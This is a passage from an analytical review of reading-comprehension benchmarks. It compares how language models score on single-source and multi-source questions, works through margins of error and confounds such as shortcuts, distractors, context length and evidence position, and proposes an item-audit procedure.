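Preventing every shortcut can produce questions that nobody would ask. One MuSiQue question asks how many Germans live in a certain colonial holding, identified only by the continent Aruba is in and the country Prazeres is in. The reader has to work out South America, Portugal and Brazil before finding the population. Schnitzler and colleagues wrote questions whose answers can't be copied from the text, and one asks for the binary code of the first letter of a playwright's first name. A low score on such a question could reflect trouble with the phrasing, or with binary code, more than with reading several texts.

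Some shortcuts may also be worth keeping. A person who sees that Kaiser Ventures had a single founder and ignores the remark about shipbuilding has read efficiently. Ordinary texts repeat one another, so a benchmark without any repetition tests reading under unusual conditions.

The objection is strongest against claims about everyday reading. If the aim is to find out whether a second source adds difficulty by itself, odd phrasing does less harm, as long as the single-source items are equally odd. A shortcut does more harm because it changes what the item measures. Designers can also avoid much of the artificiality by changing the texts instead of the question. Adding Tom Reyes of Lyon to the newspaper report removes the certain guess in Q2 without making its wording any stranger. This doesn't work for questions like the one about Kaiser Ventures, which contain more information than the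 reader needs.

### An audit of the library questions

A designer can combine these checks into a short procedure:

1. Ask the question without any text.
2. Remove each supporting text in turn and ask again, encouraging the reader to guess.
3. Ask with all the texts, and check that they support exactly one answer.
4. Repair the item, preferably by changing the texts, and repeat the first three steps.

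The table gives the likely responses of a reader who guesses whenever possible.

| Item | No text | Notice only | Report only | Both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: Who runs the library? | No answer | Rosa Vale | Rosa Vale, the only person named | Rosa Vale |
| Q2: Where did that person grow up? | No answer | No answer | Porto, the only city named | Porto |
| Q3: By how many hours did opening move? | "One", a natural guess | "One", the same guess | "One", the same guess | One |
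| Q4: Why do the texts differ? | "One is out of date" | "The other is newer" | "The hours changed in May" | The notice dates from March, before the change in May |

Q1 is a single-source item, so it needs no repair. The other three all have a weakness.

For Q2, the designer can add people and cities to the report. With one other possible city, a reader without the notice still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and with three others the chance is 25%. The report must not include details about the extra people that give the answer away. If it said that Tom Reyes runs the Oak Street library, a reader could work out by elimination that Rosa Vale runs the one on Elm Street.

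Q3 passes a strict leave-one-out test because neither text contains both times, but "one hour" is too easy to guess. If the report gave 11:30 as the new opening time, the answer would be two and a half hours, which few readers would guess.

The wording of Q4 reveals that the texts disagree, and the report mentions a change in May. The simplest fix is for the marking guide to give full credit only to answers that place the notice in March, before the change. A full-credit answer then requires the date of the notice.

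After these repairs, several models should take the tests again, since a question that one model gets wrong may be easy for another. People should also answer the two-text versions to check that the questions are still clear. If the designer compares Q2 with a single-source version, in which the notice ends "Ms Vale grew up in Porto", that version must also include Q2's extra people and cities. Otherwise the two-text version could be harder just because it mentions more people.

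## Model scores on single-source and multi-source questions within one benchmark

Some benchmarks test the same program on single-source and multi-source questions, so readers can calculate the source gap, which is the difference between its scores on the two types. Programs score lower on multi-source questions in some benchmarks and higher in others, and the direction can differ between programs within one benchmark.

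Three benchmarks report accuracy separately for single-source and multi-source questions. *XL-DocBench* and MADQA, the benchmark from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, contain questions about PDF documents and score the cross-document ones as their own category, although XL-DocBench's cross-document label doesn't guarantee that a question needs every document. The third, *MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), is a multiple-choice test of 13 reading skills built from existing datasets. Its questions about simple facts come from SQuAD, where one paragraph is enough, and its multi-hop questions come from MoreHopQA (Schnitzler and colleagues), whose answers a reader can't copy from the text.

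The table shows selected results. A positive gap means the multi-source questions were harder, and the figure after ± is a 95% margin, calculated as described below.

| Benchmark (number of single-source and multi-source items) | Model and input | Single-source | Multi-source | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *XL-DocBench* (1,354 and 165) | GPT-5.4, document text | 36.6% | 43.0% | −6.4 ± 8.0 |
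| | Claude Opus 4.6, document text | 40.1% | 37.6% | +2.5 ± 7.8 |
| | Kimi-K2.5, page images | 24.0% | 37.0% | −13.0 ± 7.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 with DeepRead, a search program | 27.0% | 12.7% | +14.3 ± 5.6 |
| *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (186 and 186) | Average of five models | 61.2% | 75.7% | −14.5 ± 9.3 |
| Ma and colleagues (132 and 200) | GPT-4o, passages supplied | 90.9% | 81.5% | +9.4 ± 7.3 |
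| | Qwen-max, passages supplied | 87.1% | 92.5% | −5.4 ± 6.8 |

The MADQA row compares cross-document questions with questions that need several pages of one document. MADQA's easier single-page questions are not included.

### How far chance can move a gap

A program's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose the program correctly answers a share p₁ of n₁ single-source questions and a share p₂ of n₂ multi-source questions. The usual 95% margin for the difference is:

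margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For GPT-5.4 on the text of the XL-DocBench documents, the two terms under the square root are 0.00017 for the single-document questions and 0.00149 for the cross-document ones. The margin is 8.0 points, so the true gap could plausibly lie between −14.4 and +1.6 points. GPT-5.4 answered 71 of the 165 cross-document questions correctly. If it had answered 60 correctly, the gap would have disappeared.

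Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small cross-document group. Thousands more single-document questions would barely narrow the margin, but about 275 cross-document questions would reduce it to the size of the gap. The formula also assumes the questions are independent, but XL-DocBench has 1,519 questions on 331 documents. One difficult document can lower the score on several questions, so the real margins are probably wider.

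*XL-DocBench* reports results for 27 combinations of model and input. The source gap was positive in 14 and negative in 13, averaging +0.9 points. (The paper subtracts in the other order, so its signs are reversed.) Some models received the whole document, cut to fit if necessary, as page images or as text recognised from those images. Others worked inside MDocAgent, SimpleDoc or DeepRead, which search the document and pass what they find to the model.

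| Input | Combinations | Range of source gaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | 5 | −13.0 to +9.4 | −0.4 |
| Recognised text | 7 | −6.4 to +8.0 | +1.6 |
| MDocAgent | 5 | −4.9 to +9.4 | −0.8 |
| SimpleDoc | 5 | −4.3 to +1.1 | −1.6 |
| DeepRead | 5 | +0.8 to +14.3 | +5.6 |

Only five of the 27 gaps are larger than their margins, and chance alone would produce one or two. Three remain under a stricter test that accounts for the 27 comparisons (a Bonferroni correction): DeepSeek-V3.2 with DeepRead (+14.3), GPT-5.2 on page images (+9.4), and Kimi-K2.5 on page images (−13.0).

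A model's gap can also change sign with the input format. GPT-5.4 had a gap of +5.0 on page images and −6.4 on text, while Kimi-K2.5 went from −13.0 on images to +4.8 on text. If cross-document questions were harder in themselves, the sign should not depend so much on the format. XL-DocBench concludes that the harder step is selecting the right document and page. With DeepRead's search, all five models lost points on cross-document questions, which fits that explanation, but four of the five losses were within the margin.

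Unanswerable questions may also affect the gap, because a program that often refuses to answer will do better in whichever group has a larger share of them, however well it reads. XL-DocBench has 218 questions that the documents don't answer. GPT-5.2 on page images got 88.3% of these right but only 22.9% of all questions, so refusals account for more than half of its correct responses. It scored only about 12% on answerable questions, so its 14.6% on cross-document questions would be close to what one would expect if few of those were unanswerable. The published scores by number of documents don't separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so this effect is only a possibility.

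### Why MADQA's cross-document questions were easier

The MADQA gap of −14.5 points is harder to put down to chance. Five models answered the same 372 questions, which gives 930 answers in each group. If those answers were independent, the margin would be only ±4.2 points. But models tend to fail on the same questions, and if all five always agreed, each group would amount to only 186 observations, with a margin of ±9.3. The truth is somewhere in between. For pairs of models with similar accuracy, the MADQA team measured an agreement of about 0.43, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If we treat that figure as the correlation among the five models, the margin is:

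9.3 × √((1 + 4 × 0.43)/5) ≈ 6.9

The gap is larger than all three margins, but it describes only these questions and these systems, and a different search method can reverse it. The MADQA team also tested 28 systems on 500 questions, chosen mainly to separate strong systems from weak ones. Cross-document questions were easier for 22 of the systems, harder for five and equally hard for one. Three of those five systems used OpenAI's built-in file search, which selects passages automatically. The agents in the table below could instead run up to nine keyword searches and look at up to five pages from each.

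| Reader | How the reader found the pages | Several pages of one document | Several documents | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Built-in file search | 36.4% | 25.0% | +11.4 |
| GPT-5 | Repeated keyword searches | 60.1% | 74.0% | −13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Repeated keyword searches | 66.8% | 73.0% | −6.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | Repeated keyword searches | 37.1% | 70.0% | −32.9 |
| People | Repeated keyword searches | 79.6% | 72.0% | +7.6 |
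| People | Correct pages supplied | 100.0% | 98.0% | +2.0 |

GPT-5's gap varied by 25 points depending on the search method, probably because pages from two documents have to share the few places in one list of results, whereas an agent can search for each document in turn. The results with Google's built-in search don't fit this explanation, since Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of −0.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of −11.7.

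Tests of search alone show the same trend as the OpenAI results. In *VL-DocIR* (2026), a benchmark for finding pages in long documents, search systems did worse on queries that needed several pages than on single-page queries, and worse still on cross-document queries. The measure was RecallAll@5, which is based on whether all the needed pages are among the first five results. One method, which added information about the whole document to each page's representation, improved results on multi-page queries over Wikipedia articles and company reports but worsened them on cross-document queries. VL-DocIR tests whether a system finds the pages, not whether it answers correctly, so its results show only one way a second document can lower scores.

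People using the same keyword search as the agents scored 7.6 points lower on cross-document questions than on single-document ones. The test set contains at most 186 questions of each kind, and even if all of them were used, the margin of error would be ±8.7 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

### Are comparisons easier?

The MADQA paper suggests that cross-document questions are easier because many ask for an explicit comparison, such as which of two events came first, and this gives the model a clear structure to follow. Questions within one document more often require connecting distant sections. The paper does not test this explanation.

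Comparison questions can also be easy to guess. One MADQA question asks which of two lesson plans, Firearms or New Mexico Justice System, suggests a lower instructor ratio. A reader who finds neither plan still has a 50% chance of being right. If a program can work out 60% of the questions in both groups, and half of the cross-document questions offer a choice of two answers, guessing adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 points, to the cross-document score only. In MADQA's test of six models without any documents, the average score was 11.2%, and chance on yes-or-no and two-way questions accounted for about 3 of those points. That average covers the whole benchmark, in which most questions need a single page, so the effect on the cross-document questions could be larger.

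Results from another benchmark count against the idea that comparisons are generally easy. In *BRIDGE*, Xiang, Han and Ding (2026) used language models to write 11,857 questions about 262 computer-science papers, each answerable from a single paper. The questions are of three types: causal questions follow a chain of causes, abstractive questions ask for a summary of the whole paper, and comparative questions mostly compare numbers. A language model marked the answers from 0 to 5. The table gives each model's score with its best prompt.

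| Model | Causal | Abstractive | Comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.77 | 4.23 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.35 | 4.48 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 3 | 4.37 | 3.85 | 3.22 |
| Qwen3 | 3.66 | 2.68 | 2.87 |

Comparative questions were hardest for three of the four models. The exception was Qwen3, whose abstractive and comparative scores are based on only 162 and 102 answers. When Gemini received three pages selected by a search step instead of the whole paper, its comparative score fell to 1.00, compared with 2.94 for causal questions.

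One BRIDGE example asks which of two tasks has the larger "Ann" size in a figure, and both are 110. The question is as clearly structured as any in MADQA, but the reader has to get two numbers from a figure, and guessing either task would be wrong. Numbers may be the main obstacle, since GPT-5 scored 4.63 on questions that relied mainly on text and 4.10 on those that relied mainly on tables. Xiang and colleagues also found almost no difference between two-hop questions (4.43) and questions with three or more hops (4.42). BRIDGE has no multi-source items, so it can't measure a gap between single-source and multi-source questions, but it shows that a comparison can be harder than other questions with the same amount of text. If MADQA's comparisons are easy, it is probably because of their answer format or their documents.

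### Scattered evidence in the single-source group

Another possible reason for MADQA's negative gap is that some of its single-source questions are unusually hard. Same-document questions were much harder when their evidence pages were less alike in content, while the difficulty of cross-document questions hardly changed.

| Difference between evidence pages (0 = identical) | Same document | Several documents | Source gap |
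|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.15 | 72.4% (29 questions) | 80.0% (18) | −7.6 |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 71.1% (38) | 80.0% (17) | −8.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 56.9% (51) | 77.7% (26) | −20.8 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 64.0% (45) | 77.2% (43) | −13.2 |
| Over 0.6 | 34.8% (23) | 72.4% (82) | −37.6 |

In the cross-document group, 82 of the 186 questions have very dissimilar evidence, compared with 23 in the same-document group. If the cross-document questions had the same mix of evidence similarity as the same-document ones, their accuracy would be about 77.8% and the gap would be −16.5, slightly larger than without matching. The gap is smallest where the evidence is most alike, which suggests that much of it comes from the difficulty of linking unlike sections of one long document.

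Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, found a similar difficulty within single documents. They gave models whole PDFs, averaging 51 pages, and asked 1,124 questions, 649 of which needed evidence from several pages. Accuracy generally fell as the number of evidence pages rose, though not steadily, and fell more clearly when those pages were further apart or formed more separate clusters. Whether the evidence came early or late made no consistent difference.

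In MADQA, by contrast, the page gap had almost no correlation with accuracy. This may be because the median MADQA document has only five pages, which leaves little room for long gaps. The tasks also differ, since MADQA's agents search for individual pages while the DocScope models had to handle the whole document at once.

To see how much of the difficulty came from finding the pages, Feng and colleagues gave four models only the correct pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.1 points and the weaker Qwen3-VL-235B gained 11.6. Supplying the relevant facts as well brought the largest improvement for all four, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reached only 92.0%. Single-source questions are therefore a demanding baseline when their evidence is scattered.

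### Benchmarks where multi-source questions were harder

In MRCEval, 25 of 28 models scored higher on the single-source questions, which need only one paragraph, than on the multi-source ones. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 75.7% on the SQuAD questions and 30.0% on the multi-hop ones. Qwen-max, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on the multi-source questions, by 5.4, 2.9 and 0.4 points, but these differences were within their margins of error. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. The multi-hop questions come from MoreHopQA, which also adds steps such as arithmetic, so the gap reflects more than the need for a second text.

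The gaps are harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of three small models got it wrong. Suppose a stronger model correctly answers 970 of 1,000 single-source questions and 850 of 1,000 multi-source ones, a gap of 12 points. The filter keeps 100 of the single-source questions and 600 of the multi-source ones, including every question the stronger model misses. The same model now scores 70% on the single-source questions (70 of 100) and 75% on the multi-source ones (450 of 600), a gap of −5 points. XL-DocBench's removal of easier questions could distort its gap in a similar way.

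Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty differently in *LiveRAG*. Their 895 questions come from a 2025 competition in which every team's system searched a large collection of web pages and used the same language model. A different model wrote 758 of the questions from one page each and 137 from two. The two-page questions either compare two things ("Who is older, Glenn Hughes or Ross Lynch?") or ask about two aspects of one subject.

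The researchers fitted an item response model, the method that PISA uses, to the competitors' scores. The average difficulty was −1.08 for single-document questions and 0.09 for multi-document ones. The two averages are on the same scale, unlike PISA's two source scales, because 105 of the questions appeared in both sessions of the competition. If every question separated strong from weak systems equally well, a system with an ability of 0 would have a 75% chance of answering the average single-document question correctly and a 48% chance of answering the average multi-document one correctly.

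The paper is inconsistent about which end of the scale is harder. In the model's formula, a higher value means a harder question, and the values' correlation of −0.97 with the average scores is consistent with this. But one section labels the lowest values "highly difficult". The formula and the correlation are more reliable than that label, so the multi-document questions were probably harder.

Part of that difference could come from how answers are scored. Each score is the harmonic mean of coverage, the share of the expected content the answer includes, and relevance, the share of its claims that are relevant. An answer that fully covers one of two aspects and ignores the other has a coverage of 0.5 and a relevance of 1, so it scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Answers to one-part questions have fewer chances to lose credit this way.

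### Ceilings and floors

Models now answer some reading questions almost perfectly, which leaves little room for a gap between single-source and multi-source scores. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave two families of models 14 multiple-choice reading questions from PISA 2018 in 43 languages. Claude models scored 98.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 95.0%, averaged over the languages and several reasoning-effort settings. The questions include the one about when the professor started her field work on Rapa Nui, which 15-year-olds find fairly hard.

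Sapenov and Savelka don't report scores by number of sources, but the overall scores limit how large a gap could be. It is largest when every error falls on a multi-source question:

largest possible source gap = overall error rate / share of multi-source questions

If three of the 14 questions needed several sources, the gap between single-source and multi-source scores could be at most about 9 points for the Claude models (0.02 / (3/14)) and about 23 points for GPT-5.1. Human readers could have a much larger gap on the same questions.

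A ceiling also makes gaps in different parts of the scale hard to compare. A model that scores 98% on single-source questions and 95% on multi-source ones has a gap of 3 points, but its error rate is two and a half times as high on the multi-source questions. As with human readers on the PISA scale, the same difference in difficulty would produce a much larger gap for a weaker model. A shrinking gap may therefore show only that models have improved overall, not that they have become better at combining texts.

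Scores near chance can also limit the gap. MRCEval offers four options per question, so random guessing gives 25%. Mistral-7B scored 57.5% on the SQuAD questions and 22.5% on the multi-hop ones, a gap of 35 points. Making the multi-hop questions harder would barely widen the gap, because the model already scores at about chance on them.

Sometimes models score near the maximum only on the easier questions. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions, each about one scientific paper. On lookup questions, which need a single passage, every model averaged at least 4.83 out of 5 for factual accuracy. On multi-hop questions within one paper, the averages ranged from 4.42 to 5.00. The lookup questions no longer separate the models by accuracy, so almost all the differences between systems come from the harder question types.

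Such lookup questions are a poor single-source group for measuring the source gap. Every model scores near the maximum on them, so any multi-source question with an ordinary difficulty, such as an extra step or a long answer, will look hard by comparison. The ResearchQA scores show that some of the gap would exist even without a second paper. A fairer comparison would use the multi-hop questions within one paper as the single-source group.

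When scores on both groups of questions are near 100%, mistakes in the answer key can also create a gap. Suppose 1% of the keys are wrong for single-source questions and 4% for multi-source ones, which are harder to write and check. A perfect reader would then have a source gap of 3 points. In MADQA, people given the correct pages scored 100.0% on same-document questions and 98.0% on cross-document ones, and either their own mistakes or faulty keys could explain the difference. Adding questions of the same quality would narrow the margin of error but not remove this bias, so someone has to check the keys for the questions that the best readers get wrong.

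## Controlled experiments on the number of texts, their length and the distractors

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* suggests that MADQA's cross-document questions may have been easier because comparison questions have a clearer structure, or because the boundaries between documents help a model organise its search. Only the second would be an effect of having several texts. The scores fit both explanations, because the two groups contain different questions about different documents, and any difference between them could have produced the gap.

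A controlled experiment asks the same question several times, changing one property of the texts while compensating for the others. The choice of starting questions also matters. Some researchers use questions that need several texts. Others add distractors to single-source questions, which shows how extra texts disturb reading but not how much difficulty combining texts adds.

### Fewer texts at the same length

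Lior, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *SEAM*, combined six datasets of tasks on sets of documents, such as summarising news coverage or answering MuSiQue's multi-hop questions. They point out that a set of documents has no single storyline or natural order, and that its writers repeat and contradict one another without saying so. They ran seven open models ten times each, varying the wording of the instructions and the order of the documents. Input length did not correlate with a model's success in any of the datasets. This only weakly suggests that length was not the main difficulty, because the longer inputs belonged to different questions.

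Some of the same researchers then varied the number of texts while keeping their total length constant. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) took MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable validation questions and cut each question's 20 paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and finally only the two to four supporting ones. Each time, they extended the remaining paragraphs with surrounding text from the original articles to restore the total length, and they kept the evidence in about the same position. MuSiQue's questions are multi-source, except for those that a model can answer through shortcuts.

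The experiments used a small and a large version of three models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2. Llama and Gemma usually scored 5% to 10% better with fewer texts, though the effect was weaker in the small versions. Qwen2 scored about the same with any number of texts. Memorized answers do not explain the scores, because the models had an F1 of only 0.01 to 0.05 without any texts.

In a second test, the team replaced MuSiQue's distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs, and the large models did better as the number of texts rose. This complicates the first result, because random texts should also have hurt performance if having many texts were harmful in itself.

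One explanation that fits both tests is that the kind of distracting text changed along with the number of texts. MuSiQue's own distractors resemble the question. Removing them and lengthening the other paragraphs replaced them with neighbouring text that was not chosen to resemble the question. With random distractors, the change probably had the opposite effect, since it replaced unrelated paragraphs with more text from the supporting articles, which at least share a topic with the question. In both tests, the models would then have done worse when more of the irrelevant text was on topic. Levy and colleagues also suspect that similar documents confuse the models.

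Every version of a question in this experiment needed the same two to four supporting texts, so the result concerns how many texts a model has to look through, not how many it has to combine. The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. Given only the supporting texts, the best reached an F1 of 0.61 and the worst 0.19.

### Distractors that resemble the source

*MUDDLE* tested the effect of distractor similarity directly, using single-source questions. It took 270 human-written questions about 85 long PDF documents and asked each one with its source document alone, then with two or four similar or random documents added.

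For each source document, the team searched for distractors on the same topic and removed any that might contain the answer, first with the help of a language model and then by hand. The random distractors were documents chosen in this way for other questions, so both kinds had 10 to 40 pages. A language model judged the answers.

| Model | Source alone | Two similar | Two random | Four similar | Four random |
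|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

With two distractors, similar documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 3.0 points more than random ones, and with four they lowered it by 4.1 points more. These differences equal 8 and 11 questions out of 270. Across both numbers of distractors, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the team based its main conclusion on GPT-5 mini because that model's scores varied most between conditions, which makes finding an effect more likely. Averaged over all three models, similar documents lowered scores by 1.1 points more than random ones with two distractors and 1.7 points more with four. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four similar documents than with four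 random ones.

The team matched the distractors by page count, but their lengths in characters match less closely. With two distractors, the typical context had about 278,000 characters in the similar condition, 11% more than the 251,000 in the random one. This difference probably doesn't explain GPT-5 mini's 3-point loss. Adding two random documents more than doubled its context from about 116,000 characters without lowering its score, so another 27,000 characters are unlikely to have lowered it by 3 points. The team says that it cannot fully separate the effect of similarity from that of the remaining difference in length.

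Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, found a larger effect in much smaller models. Their questions, from SQuAD, are also single-source. Each context had 20 excerpts of about 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the passages that a keyword search ranked highest for the question. In the easier version, they replaced 15 of these with real passages from far down the ranking. They also removed every distractor that contained the answer's wording.

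Given only the answer excerpt, Phi-2 gave an exactly matching answer to 52.5% of the questions. This fell to 24.5% with 19 strong distractors and rose to 30.5% when 15 of them were replaced. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 51.5% to 22.0% and then to 26.5%. That last increase was within the margin of error, but its increase in F1, from 38.7 to 45.5, was not. Replacing the strongest distractors thus recovered about a fifth of Phi-2's loss. Length alone does not explain the rest of the loss, because four strong distractors remained and the models still had to choose among 20 excerpts.

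The effect also depended on excerpt length. When excerpts had 80 words instead of 50, Qwen2.5-1.5B's recovery in F1 shrank from 6.8 points to 2.0, and its recovery in exact match disappeared. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts keep more of the context that identifies the right passage. For example, "The library opens at 9 on Saturdays" could describe many libraries, but a slightly longer excerpt might mention that the library is on Elm Street.

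These findings matter for multi-source items because their supporting texts are usually about the same thing. In Q3 (by how many hours did Saturday opening move?), the notice and the newspaper report each give an opening time, so a reader looking for one time can be distracted by the other. Some of the difficulty of a multi-source item may therefore come from the similarity of its texts, which can also make a single-source item difficult.

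### Longer contexts

In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared how SQuAD and HotpotQA scores change as irrelevant text is added. For 200 questions from each dataset, they kept a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer and put unrelated passages in front of it until the context reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The table gives the share of answers that matched the key exactly and the source gap calculated from those shares.

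| Model and dataset | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| Source gap | +6.0 | +18.5 | +26.5 | +26.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Source gap | +4.0 | +22.5 | +29.5 | +26.0 |

With 200 questions in each group, the 95% margin of error on GPT-4.1's gap is about ±9.6 points at the shortest length and ±9.4 at the longest, so chance does not explain the gap's growth. In the paper's table, the HotpotQA loss is about four times the SQuAD loss for GPT-4.1 and ten times for GPT-4.1 mini, although the abstract describes it as nearly twice as large.

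Dhara and Sheth explain the pattern with a simple model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input. If the useful text has s tokens in a context of L tokens, and the model spreads its attention evenly, the useful text receives a share s/L. A question that takes k steps needs this to work k times:

chance of success ∝ (s/L)ᵏ

At 2,048 tokens, s/L is 1/8, so the formula predicts that one-step accuracy falls to an eighth of its level at 256 tokens and two-step accuracy to a sixty-fourth. GPT-4.1 kept 90% of its SQuAD accuracy and 53% of its HotpotQA accuracy. The formula correctly predicts which dataset has the larger drop, but irrelevant text reduces real models' accuracy far less than it predicts.

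The HotpotQA half of the experiment has a more serious problem, because a window of 256 tokens around the answer may leave out one of the two supporting paragraphs. The model would then have to guess, like a reader who answers Q2 from the newspaper report alone. Such guesses fail more often when other texts contain rival answers, so the steep fall on HotpotQA could come from shortcuts that stopped working. For yes-or-no questions, the window could contain neither paragraph, because the word "yes" may not occur in the texts. It is therefore uncertain how many of the HotpotQA items could still be answered by combining both paragraphs, as intended.

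NovelHopQA kept all the evidence in the text, so it better supports the idea that longer texts hurt performance more on multi-step questions. But each of its questions concerned a single novel. If the extra steps make a question sensitive to length, a single-source question should be as sensitive as a multi-source question with the same number of steps.

### Many entries in one question

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models eight tasks that require judging each entry and then counting, for example, how many film reviews are positive or how many numbers are odd. They used only entries that all the models had handled correctly one at a time, and put between 2 and 2,000 of them into a single prompt.

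Success declined slowly until prompts had somewhere between 20 and 100 entries, then fell sharply. With 1,000 or more entries, no model got more than 40% of the totals right. The number of entries had a rank correlation of −0.61 with success, compared with −0.37 for the length of the prompt. Prompts with more entries are also longer, but among prompts with the same number of entries, length had almost no correlation with success (between −0.05 and 0.12). Adding irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the average length of an entry also made little difference. But the added text was always the same few sentences about green grass and blue sky, so it was much easier to ignore than a look-alike document.

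The collapse may result from small error rates compounding over many entries. If errors are independent, a model that judges each entry correctly 99.9% of the time gets all of 200 entries right about 82% of the time, but all of 2,000 only about 14% of the time. A model that answers an entry correctly once, when given it alone, may still be less than 99.9% reliable on it. The models could also output at most 20,000 tokens, or ten per entry at the largest size. Counting errors contributed too, since models sometimes classified every entry correctly but gave the wrong total.

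Some of these tasks fit the definition of a multi-source item because they use film reviews by different people, which are separate sources. Others use only numbers. None of the tasks require the reader to connect one entry with another, as in Q2, or explain a disagreement, as in Q4. Typical multi-source items also need two to four texts, far fewer than the models were given when their performance collapsed.

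### Where the evidence sits

A question with two supporting texts is more likely than a question with one to have evidence in a position where the model reads poorly. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) studied this in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, using 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a dataset of invented news events. Each question needs exactly two documents. They gave each question 18 documents, divided these into a beginning, a middle and an end of six documents each, and moved the two supporting texts around.

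The distance between the supporting texts mattered little. On MuSiQue, separating them by up to five places within one block changed accuracy by 1.9 points on average, while moving both to a different block changed it by 8.3 points. On NeoQA, position mattered less.

Zhang and colleagues also split the pair across blocks and describe the result as a "weakest link" effect, in which accuracy falls to the level of the worse position. Their figures show something milder:

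| Model | Both at the beginning | Both in the middle | One in each | Product rule for one in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 29.7% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7% | 28.2% | 30.1% | 31.7% |

The last column gives the split score expected if the model finds each text independently, with a probability that depends only on the block. If that probability is a at the beginning and b in the middle, accuracy is proportional to a² when both texts are at the beginning, b² when both are in the middle and ab when they are split. The expected split score is therefore the square root of the product of the other two scores. The measured split scores are about 2 points lower, so splitting the texts reduces accuracy slightly more than expected from their positions alone, but accuracy is still higher than when both texts are in the weaker block.

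The five models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same patterns. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, it did as well with 18 documents as with only the two supporting ones. Placement may therefore matter less for current models, most of which reason this way. Every question required two documents, so the experiment did not test whether needing only one would have been easier.

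### Planted sentences

In a needle test, researchers plant a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask about it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* includes a needle test with two facts planted in a long list of other facts, for example that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand and that the company is based in Mumbai. The question for this pair was which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of such questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. Joining two distant facts is almost a solved problem when no other fact resembles the answer, even at that length. The list counts as one source, though, because it has no authors or dates.

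The team's harder test hides the sentences in extracts from books. One planted sentence states that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-hop question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-hop question asks who cannot eat Brandade, and answering it requires knowing that Brandade is a fish dish. The table gives the accuracy of five models when they did not have to cite evidence for their answers.

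| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 1 million characters | Two-hop, 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69% | 100% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 63% | 50% | 25% |

Each score is based on only 16 cases, so one case changes it by about 6 points, and Gemini 3 Flash's better two-hop score in the longer context is probably noise. Still, the extra step made questions harder for most models, even though the one-hop and two-hop questions depend on the same planted sentence. An experiment that compares one-hop questions on one text with two-hop questions on two texts would count this added difficulty as part of the source gap.

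In another version, the team planted a second sentence stating that Brandade is made with salted cod. The model then had to find two sentences but no longer needed to know the dish. GLM-5.2 answered 79% of these questions correctly across all context lengths. With only the first sentence planted, it averaged 54% in contexts of up to 100,000 characters, where the task should have been easier. The lengths do not match exactly, but a second piece of evidence can evidently help a model by supplying a fact it would otherwise have to remember.

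The team then made the second sentence false, for example by claiming that falafel contains minced lamb, and told the models to answer only from the text. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and only Gemini 3 Flash did not lose accuracy. Here the text contradicts the model's knowledge of the world, whereas in Q4 two texts contradict each other and the reader has to explain why by looking at their dates. The planted sentences have no dates, and a model could pass the falafel test by trusting whatever it reads, which would not help it with Q4.

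### The same facts in one text or two

The table sorts the experiments by the number of texts that a question needs.

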